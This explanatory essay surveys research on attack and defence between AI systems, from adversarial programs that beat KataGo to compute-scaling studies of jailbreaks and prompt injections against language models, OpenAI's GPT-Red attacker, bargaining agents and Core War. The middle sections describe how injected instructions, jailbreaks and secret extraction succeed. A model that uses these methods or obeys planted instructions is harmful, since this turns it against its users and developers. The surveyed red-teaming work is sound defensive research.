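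Elo ratings can't describe the adversary's results. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but its results against amateurs imply a rating far below that. Contest theory's ratio formula also fails, because the adversary had a seventh of KataGo's compute, and with any positive exponent the formula makes the side with more compute the favourite.

KataGo improved slowly with more search. The adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72% when it searched ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo's odds of winning improved about 14-fold for roughly 2,400 times as much search, which corresponds to a decisiveness of about 0.34. At that rate, KataGo would need another sixteenfold increase, or most of a day per move, to win half its games. This estimate is rough because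 the figure for ten million positions comes from only 50 games.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

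### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which a system learns from attacks against it. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it then won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions.

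In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. They also built a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of neural network that processes images differently from KataGo's, to test whether the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness.

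In the table, an attacker's compute includes the cost of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's | Positions the defender searches per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Same | New ring attack | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
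| Same | Same | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| Same | Same | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Same | Same | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Separately trained adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

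None of the defences stopped newly trained attackers. The gift attack, which used 6% of the defender's compute, was also a new kind of attack. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from taking one back. The 91% win rate was against a very strong player, since KataGo is stronger than the best humans even when it searches only 64 positions.

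More search protected the defended programs better against some adversaries than others. Against the separately trained adversary, the nine-round version of KataGo lost 81% of games, but only 4% when it searched eight times as many positions. Against the adversary from the last round, searching sixteen times as many positions reduced its losses only from 59% to 42%. An attack that works against a program with little search may therefore fail when the program searches more, but a more compute-intensive attack may still work.

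The vision transformer result shows that KataGo's type of network isn't the cause of the weakness. But it doesn't show that an attacker can win with far less compute than the defender. The attacker used more than four times as much compute in total, because the defender had only a short training run. Just adapting the original adversary took about 410 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), nearly three quarters of the defender's 563.

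Defence can also make a program weaker in ordinary games. With equal search, the nine-round version of KataGo lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it had started from, even though it had used more compute in total.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the offence–defence balance in Go seems to favour attackers. This holds if the compute used for an attack is compared with the compute used to build the defender, but not if it is compared with the compute used to repair the defender. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. The attackers won because they always trained last, so each new adversary could practise against a program that had stopped learning.

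A defender that keeps learning might do better. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary needed more compute for each gain in its win rate once KataGo had trained against it, and they think that after enough training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could take too much compute to be practical. Tseng and colleagues suggest two approaches that they didn't test: generating attacks with less compute, so that the defender can learn from many more of them, or updating the defender while an attacker is still practising against it.

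### Why both results hold

A strong general player has to cope with every position its opponents might reach, so it spreads its compute over the whole game. An exploiter needs to find only one kind of position that its opponent misjudges, and a way to reach it. Jones's Hex players all learned by playing themselves, and none trained specifically against another, so their ratings measure general strength, which rises with compute.

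Playing against itself can leave a program with undetected weaknesses, because its opponent is a copy that shares them and won't play the moves that expose them. Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely cause of KataGo's weakness, having ruled out the type of network. In theory, a perfect player can't be exploited however much compute its opponent uses, but KataGo only approximates one. It can be far better than any human on average and still play terribly in a few positions.

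Access to the opponent made these attacks much easier. Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs it had never played before. But Pelrine, who understood the trick and could adapt it, also beat Leela Zero. Keeping a system secret therefore protects it better against automatic attacks than against someone who has found the same weakness in a similar system.

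Access to the model itself is even more dangerous. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker with a copy of the defender's network can use it to play and win half the games without any training. An attacker who can only query the network has to spend compute on training, but can aim to win much more than half.

Compute still mattered in these attacks. The ring adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as many as the passing adversary, and the later defences made some attacks harder. A side with more compute could also search for weaknesses in its opponent's system, or in its own before an opponent finds them. Wang and colleagues fixed one side's program and gave the other side all the time it needed to study it. Their results show that a much stronger program can still lose if it doesn't adapt, but not which side would win if both could attack and adapt.

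### Exploiting players of other games

A copy of AlphaZero for Go had the same problem as KataGo. According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against this copy. The exploiter won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched 800 positions per move.

In some games, more training does make a player harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports on Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained a new opponent to exploit each of several frozen versions of Solly. The opponent earned about 1 unit per round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps, but about 0.25 against more advanced versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would have earned 2 units per round. General training had removed most of Solly's easy weaknesses, though some remained.

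Another approach is to train a player against a varied group of opponents instead of a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues suggested this might make Go programs more robust, though it would take more compute. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the approach in the fighting game Street Fighter. Players trained this way were harder to exploit than one trained only against the game's built-in opponents, but the researchers could still exploit them.

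The details of training can matter too. In rock, paper, scissors, a program learning against itself may switch to paper to beat rock, then to scissors, then back to rock, and never settle on the safe strategy of choosing at random. A common remedy is to pull the program towards an earlier version of itself. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) compared two ways of doing this, one using a snapshot replaced every 200 updates and the other using a running average of the program's past versions.

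With standard settings, 10 of 40 training runs with the snapshot produced an easily exploited player, compared with none of the 40 runs with the running average. Across a wider range of settings, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The running average also helped only in games where ordinary self-play kept cycling through the same strategies, so a developer would first have to know whether its game was one of them.

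## Experiments on attacking and defending language models

The attackers that beat KataGo used less compute than its developers, but they trained against a program that had stopped learning. Experiments on language models make it easier to separate the effect of compute from the effect of facing a fixed opponent, because researchers have varied the compute on each side, the quality of each side's model and the order in which the two sides train.

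Most attacks on language models are of two kinds. A *jailbreak* gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys the attacker instead. Developers also attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice they call *red-teaming*. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker intended.

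### Varying the compute on both sides

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how extra compute affects attack and defence. They used two families of open-weight models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers, which answer a single question about a text, such as whether an email is spam. The attacker searched automatically for a short string that, when added to the text, turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Classifiers are simpler than chatbots, but it is always clear whether an attack on one has worked.

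Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When the task was to judge film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when the task was to detect spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Using more compute helped the attacker against models of every size. In the fitted curves, the attacker's odds of success rise as a power of the compute it uses, as they would under contest theory's ratio formula if the defender's resources stayed fixed.

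The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

Adversarial training took little compute compared with training the original model. On spam, an attack using a millionth of the original training compute succeeded half the time against undefended models. After adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

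For the defence, Howe and colleagues counted the compute used for the extra training and for finding attacks to train on. For the attack, they counted the compute used on one text, since an attacker may need only one success. In the spam example, one attack therefore takes a tenth as much compute as the defence. An attacker who tried ten texts would use as much compute as the defender and, at a success rate just under 10%, could expect about one success. But the defender uses that compute only once, however many attackers there are.

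### What a slope below 1 means

The researchers then asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep its success rate at 2% as the defender spends more. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to

A = k × D^s

Here D is defence compute, A is the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate, k is a constant and s is the slope of the line. If s = 1, doubling D doubles A, so the success rate stays the same when both sides double their compute. In the experiments, s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute.

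Suppose that s = 0.5. If the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only ten times as much to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker that also uses 100 times as much therefore has ten times what it needs, and will succeed more than 2% of the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe had this kind of contest in mind when they argued that the offence–defence balance can depend on how much both sides spend.

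The slope describes how the odds change as budgets grow, so an attacker can still lose most of the time when the slope is below 1. At a success rate of 2%, for example, the defender stops 49 attacks out of 50.

The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from those used in training. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one, but changing where the attacker put its string weakened their protection. When the string moved slightly, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it moved far, no model reliably resisted.

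### Why larger models might favour the defender

The slope applies to a defender who keeps the same model, but a defender with a growing budget can also switch to a larger one. Attacking a larger model takes more compute, because the attacker has to run the target many times during its search. Larger models also need fewer rounds of adversarial training, although each round takes more compute.

Larger models have higher lines on the graph. A defender who moves to a larger model while also putting more compute into defence therefore jumps to a higher line, and may gain on the attacker even though no single line is steep enough to allow this. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending.

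Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data to measure how defence compute changes with model size. Canale registered the method before examining the results, and used eight model sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters. On spam, the defence compute needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger needed about 4 times as much defence compute (95% range 2.6 to 6), but its original training took ten times as much compute. Defence therefore fell as a share of the total, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

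Canale's attacker always used the same number of search steps, and each step takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger. Attack compute therefore rises tenfold while defence compute rises fourfold, which is equivalent to a slope of about 1.7. But this leaves out the compute needed to build the larger model, which also rises tenfold and far exceeds the compute used to defend it. If building the model counts as part of defence, neither side gains. The trend helps a developer who wanted a larger model anyway more than one who would build it only for protection.

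The exponent of 0.60 may be too low. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, against attacks that became stronger more quickly. Canale thinks this probably made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do. The four smallest sizes all trained for the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 has a range from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

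The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49. When the models trained only against a weaker attack that tried random strings, none reached the 10% target with any amount of compute in the data. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models, which do far more than classify text.

### When one model is more capable than the other

The attacker in these experiments was a search program, but when language models attack each other, the attacker's ability matters too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets. The attackers were open-weight models whose safeguards the researchers had removed so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacker used methods modelled on those of human testers and had up to 25 attempts to get its target to answer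 each of 50 harmful requests.

The researchers measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. Let a and t be the odds that the attacker and the target answer a test question correctly, so that a model scoring 80% has odds of 4. The researchers' median curve can then be written as

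odds of a successful attack = 0.45 × (a / t)^1.73

This has the same form as the ratio formula, with test performance in place of resources and a handicap for the attacker. The attack succeeds on 31% of requests if both models score 60%, on 71% if the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, and on 8% if those scores are reversed. The exponent of 1.73 isn't comparable with the 1.25 for Hex, because the Hex exponent applies to compute and this one to test performance. Extra training compute helps in this kind of contest only if it makes the model more capable.

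Four early models from Meta's Llama family resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that intensive safety training was responsible, though some of these models also refused harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Developers can therefore make a model harder to attack without making it more capable, at least if they accept some loss of usefulness.

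A weak model trained specifically to attack might also do much better than the curve predicts from its test score, just as KataGo's adversary beat KataGo while playing Go badly. So far, however, specialised attackers have often done poorly against newer targets. Among general models, scores in the social sciences predicted attack success better than scores in science and mathematics. This may be because persuasion matters in these attacks, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

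### Whether longer reasoning protects a model

A defender can also use more inference compute, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied both how much the models reasoned and the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts or the length of the attack.

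When the rule was clear, more reasoning usually helped the model resist attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In many tests of this kind, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, even though it had no adversarial training for the task. On harmful requests, attackers could often find a wording that didn't clearly break the rules. More reasoning then gave much less protection, because it can't fill a gap in the rules.

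In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open-weight models. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions with the longest reasoning and 35% with the shortest. Its success rate at keeping secrets from users who tried to extract them also rose with longer reasoning, from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests.

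Using 160 times as much reasoning, QwQ-32B cut the attacker's odds of success by a factor of about 5.6, which corresponds to a decisiveness of about 0.34. KataGo gained about as much from searching longer against its adversary. Both estimates are rough, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both defenders needed a great deal of extra compute for a moderate gain.

If the attacker can read the reasoning, thinking for longer can make a model less secure. Suppose each token has a probability p of revealing a secret. The chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it is then

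1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token of a model's reasoning independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being unwanted, the chance of at least one unwanted token is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one of the models that Wu and colleagues tested against prompt injections, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of unwanted content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. They point out that this content doesn't always do harm, because the final answer may still be safe. Hiding the reasoning reduces the risk, but a model that uses tools while it reasons could still take a harmful action before it gives an answer.

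The benefit of inference compute also depends on earlier training. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked three small models that read both images and text, each with a different amount of adversarial training. They increased inference compute by repeating an instruction that told the model which information to trust. They counted how many steps an attacker needed to find a change to the image that fooled the model.

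| Adversarial training | Steps needed without the instruction | With the instruction repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
| Light | 7 | 9 |
| Heavy | 25 | 63 |

The extra compute helped much more when the model was already hard to attack. When the researchers made the attacker's changes to the image smaller, the lightly trained model also benefited more, and the number of steps rose from 19 to 27. Two far larger models, which had 72 and 90 billion parameters but no adversarial training, gained little from step-by-step reasoning about manipulated images. A defender therefore can't rely on inference compute to make up for missing adversarial training.

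Using longer reasoning as a general defence also takes a lot of compute. Adversarial training is done once, but longer reasoning adds compute to every request, including those from ordinary customers, unless the developer can tell which requests are attacks.

### GPT-Red

The largest experiment of this kind trained the attacker and the defenders together. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models, mainly with prompt injections. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and learned by trial, receiving a reward when an attack worked. The defenders received a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't succeed just by refusing to do anything.

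The training took about as much compute as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red could usually change one search result, email or similar item that the defender would read, or a few files. It could test a limited number of drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. Sometimes it also saw everything the defender did in response.

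Attackers trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. When only the attacker was learning, it became good mainly at beating the defender it practised on, much as KataGo's adversary did. Training against many defenders taught attackers to look for each one's weaknesses.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, in a test based on a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this difference came from GPT-Red's ability to test draft attacks on the target first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could also test drafts, though not as well as GPT-Red.

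OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train GPT-5.6's predecessors, and each new model resisted GPT-Red better than the last. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6. The table gives other results for GPT-5.6.

| Test | Attack success rate against GPT-5.6 |
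|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model itself | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Below 4% |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human-written attacks from the contest | 0% |

The results in the third row are much weaker, because OpenAI had chosen especially successful attacks or unfamiliar tasks for these tests. Some of the failures may also be grading errors. Even so, GPT-5.6 was much less protected outside the conditions it had trained on. OpenAI reports that the model lost no ordinary capabilities, whereas the defended version of KataGo became weaker in normal games.

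### When one company pays for both sides

OpenAI wanted the defender to win, so this wasn't a contest between rivals. It passed GPT-Red's discoveries on to GPT-5.6, then tested GPT-5.6 against an attacker that had trained only on models up to GPT-5.5. Unlike in the Go experiments, the defender trained last, and it stopped more than 96% of attacks.

GPT-Red could still revise its drafts during the test, so it wasn't limited to old attacks. A harder test would let it resume training against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure how much compute it needs to become effective again.

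The experiment does show that a developer can turn compute into security by finding attacks before outsiders do. The compute it uses to find them is then part of the defence, and Howe and colleagues counted it that way. A wealthy developer can search far more thoroughly than a small group of hackers. As with software flaws, searching helps most if outsiders would otherwise find the same weaknesses.

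The developer can also test its own model as often as it likes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. An A100 can do about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, so the search used at most about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the compute in the largest training runs. A state or a large company could afford that much compute, but it would find it harder to send so many hostile queries to a model on OpenAI's servers without being noticed.

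Attackers don't have this problem with open-weight models, because they can run them privately as often as their chips allow. Extra compute is therefore likely to help attackers more against open-weight models than against models that only the developer can run.

Outsiders have some advantages over GPT-Red, which had to follow OpenAI's rules about what an attacker could change and had less training in attacks that use images or long conversations. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find types of attack that GPT-Red did not find.

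Outsiders can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 34% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 50. Real attempts often aren't independent, and the models OpenAI sells have other safeguards that these tests left out. But OpenAI tested its own product, so similar results from outside testers would be stronger evidence.

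### More compute, a better model and the last move

The attackers in these experiments had three advantages that are easy to confuse. More compute lets an attacker search for longer with the same method. A better model finds stronger attacks in the same number of attempts. An attacker who moves last can study a target that has stopped changing.

Howe and colleagues varied compute, but the attacker always went last, against a model that had finished its adversarial training. The slope below 1 therefore applies to attackers that have the last move, and it might be different if the defender kept training during the attack. GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 trained in the opposite order, so the low success rate in that experiment can't be credited to compute alone either. An experiment could isolate the effect of compute by giving both sides equally capable models, letting them take turns training, and varying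 only their budgets.

Compute can help a side gain the other two advantages, since a developer with more chips can train a better model and update it more often. But an attacker can get the last move with little compute, because developers sometimes release a model and leave it unchanged.

The formula from Panfilov and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how quickly protection could wear off. Suppose a company releases a model that scores 80% on the test when the best available attacker scores 60%. By the formula, attacks succeed on 8% of requests. If a new open-weight model also scores 80%, the rate rises to 31%, and if a later one scores 90%, it rises to 65%. The rate rises even though the company's model is no worse than at release, because attackers can use the new models without paying to train them.

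## Experiments with agents that bargain and programs that fight

A bargain can benefit both sides, unlike an attack on a language model. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $40 difference between their limits is the *surplus* they divide. At $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $15. A more capable agent might find deals that create more surplus, which can help both sides, or it might take a larger share at the other side's expense.

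### Measuring a fair share

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested which of these happens in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. They had more than 30 language models play over 5,000 games in which the agents divided up items, bargained over a treaty or decided together which projects to fund. They varied how strongly the agents' interests conflicted and how many agents took part, up to ten. They measured capability by the models' Elo ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

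A Princeton undergraduate thesis, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), studies the same kinds of game and compares each agent's result with a fair baseline. For items and treaties, the baseline is the *Nash bargaining solution*, the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In an invented example, a camera, a tent and a stove are worth 6, 2 and 2 to agent A and 2, 6 and 4 to agent B, and neither agent gets anything without a deal.

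| A gets | B gets | Value to A | Value to B | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent and stove | Camera | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Camera and stove | Tent | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |
| Camera | Tent and stove | 6 | 10 | 16 | 60 |

The last row is the Nash solution. Both agents prefer the second row to the first, but in the second row A gets 2 more than its fair share and B gets 4 less. A stronger agent can therefore exploit a weaker one and still leave it better off than an inefficient bargain would.

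For shared projects, the thesis uses *Lindahl cost sharing*, in which each agent pays in proportion to its benefit. If a project costs 90 and is worth 80 to one agent and 40 to another, they pay 60 and 30.

Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents increased the joint surplus and also took more from weaker agents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of today's leading models. Giving a model more compute for reasoning did not reliably get it better terms. A side with spare chips may therefore need a better model, not just longer reasoning, to gain from them in bargaining.

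The structure of the game also mattered. Zhang and colleagues report that differences in capability had the most stable effects in treaty bargaining. In the thesis, treaties and item allocation both showed strong signs of exploitation, while agents in the funding game mainly had trouble coordinating when money was short. The two accounts differ too much on treaties to establish which structure best protects weaker agents. Item allocation may be risky for weaker agents because only one agent can have each item, whereas everyone can benefit from a shared project.

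The conference version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that more capability no longer brought steady gains when the agents' interests conflicted strongly. In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two agents, stronger agents often kept their advantage and sometimes increased it, partly by forming coalitions.

### What a weaker agent costs its owner

In *Project Deal* (2026), a field trial by Anthropic, 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then bargained in four parallel markets without consulting the employees. In two markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest.

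People exchanged the goods in only one market, where all the agents used Opus. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The comparison between Opus and Haiku comes from the other markets, where the belongings and preferences were real but people didn't exchange anything.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was about an eighth of that. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they might be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

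The people who got worse prices mostly didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. That difference could be due to chance, but a survey of 28 people is usually too small to detect a preference of that size.

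Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that better models get better deals, but *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar pattern in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and houses. Six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, bargained with each other, and the larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

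Compared with deals between equally strong agents, a weak buyer facing a strong seller paid 1% to 2% more, while a weak seller facing a strong buyer took in 7% to 14% less. The weak seller's costs stayed the same, so its profits fell by a larger percentage than its revenue.

Some of these losses came more from mistakes than from an opponent's skill. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases. Some buyers with large budgets revealed them early and then agreed to pay more than the list price.

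A weaker side can still do better by trading than by refusing. An owner who wanted at least $30 for the broken bike would gain from selling it for $38, though less than from selling it for $65. The weaker side loses this protection if its agent accepts deals worse than no deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

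### When the more capable model gets less

Capability mattered less for how buyer and seller divided the surplus in these supply contracts. The strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus and the weakest 91.0%, but each side's share depended more on which company had made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. As a seller, Qwen's most capable version kept only 27% against other companies' best models.

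Among OpenAI's models, the more capable buyer did slightly better. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5 mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because capability can help on average across 30 models even if some companies' models are unusually generous or tough.

The biggest influence on the division was patience. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. Suppose a deal one round later is worth a fraction d₁ of its present value to the first side and d₂ to the second. If the first side expects a share x when it makes the offer, and the second expects y when it does, each has to offer the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

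x = 1 − d₂·y and y = 1 − d₁·x

Solving these gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁·d₂)

If each side loses 10% of the value per round, the first side gets 53%. If the first side loses only 5% per round while its opponent loses 20%, it gets 83%. A richer side can therefore get a larger share even if its AI is no better, because it loses less by waiting.

Liang and Xu found that the patience they assigned to the two agents explained 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced. An owner can tell an agent to act more patiently than the owner is, without using any extra resources. In the experiment, each agent knew the other's stated patience, but a real opponent might not believe the claim.

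Training for the task can also outweigh size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer model with 30 billion parameters by trial and error. When it made a deal, its reward was its share of the surplus, so buying the $40-to-$80 bicycle for $50 would have earned 0.75. It got nothing if the talks failed and a penalty if it offered more than its budget.

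The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Many talks then ended in deadlock, until it learned to make concessions and argue for its price. After training, it took more surplus than leading models over ten times its size. Unlike the adversary that beat KataGo, it also did well against stronger sellers it had not faced in training, though those sellers had no chance to train against it.

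### When both sides upgrade

In Project Deal, Opus raised the price by $2.68 when it sold and lowered it by $2.45 when it bought, compared with Haiku. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only about $0.23. Each side has a reason to pay for the better agent, especially if the other already has one, but neither would gain much on price once both had it. They could still benefit if the better agents found more deals.

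Biologists call a similar pattern the *Red Queen hypothesis*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. A species may have to keep adapting just to hold its own, because its competitors are adapting too. Two AI rivals can also both become stronger without either gaining on the other.

Researchers can study this process with *Core War*, a programming game from 1984. Programs called *warriors* share a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including each other's code, and a warrior wins by making its opponents run an instruction that stops them. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some make many copies of themselves, and others search for an opponent's code before attacking.

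*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI, used a language model to evolve warriors, which are programs that fight each other. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the programs and suggested changes to them, and simulated battles showed which versions were best. The search kept the best warrior of each of many behavioural types to avoid committing too early to one approach. Each round's winner stayed fixed, and the next warrior had to beat the earlier winners.

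The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. At least one evolved warrior could beat or tie the human warrior in 96.3% of cases, but a typical evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of the human warriors. Most of the evolved warriors were specialists, like the adversary that beat KataGo.

Over more rounds, the warriors became stronger in general, not only against their latest opponents. In 96 runs with different starting warriors, new winners beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written warriors they had not trained against. This happened even when each warrior trained only against the previous winner. One of the best warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones.

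Training against the whole history of winners also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors loops among three warriors by 77%. Warriors from separate runs became more alike in which opponents they did well or badly against, though their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak and only showed up when the researchers combined many runs.

Larger language models brought no significant improvement in early tests. Testing many versions in battle may have made up for the small model's limitations. If so, a side could use its compute for more simulated battles instead of a bigger model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 440* that he expects millions of agents in cybersecurity and the economy to improve through similar competition. His comparison fits best where agents can fail repeatedly without serious consequences, since a Core War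 program can lose thousands of battles harmlessly, while a company can't replay a failed negotiation with a customer.

### Whether the leader stays ahead

The Core War study used the same language model to write every evolved warrior, so it can't show whether a stronger side keeps its lead when both adapt. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight models of different ability. In each tournament, two models wrote programs that competed over 15 rounds in one of six games, including Core War. Between rounds, both models could study the results and revise their programs.

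In Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next 18.2% of the time with two players and 48.4% of the time with six. If luck alone had decided each round, the winner would have changed 50% of the time with two players and 83% with six. Leaders therefore tended to stay ahead in both cases, even though every player could adapt.

Models that fell behind rarely recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to rethink their strategies. Part of the drop would occur anyway, because a model that has just lost is more likely to face a strong opponent.

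No model led in every game. The ratings imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would beat GPT-5 in about 68% of tournaments in BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid, but lose to it in about 88% of poker tournaments.

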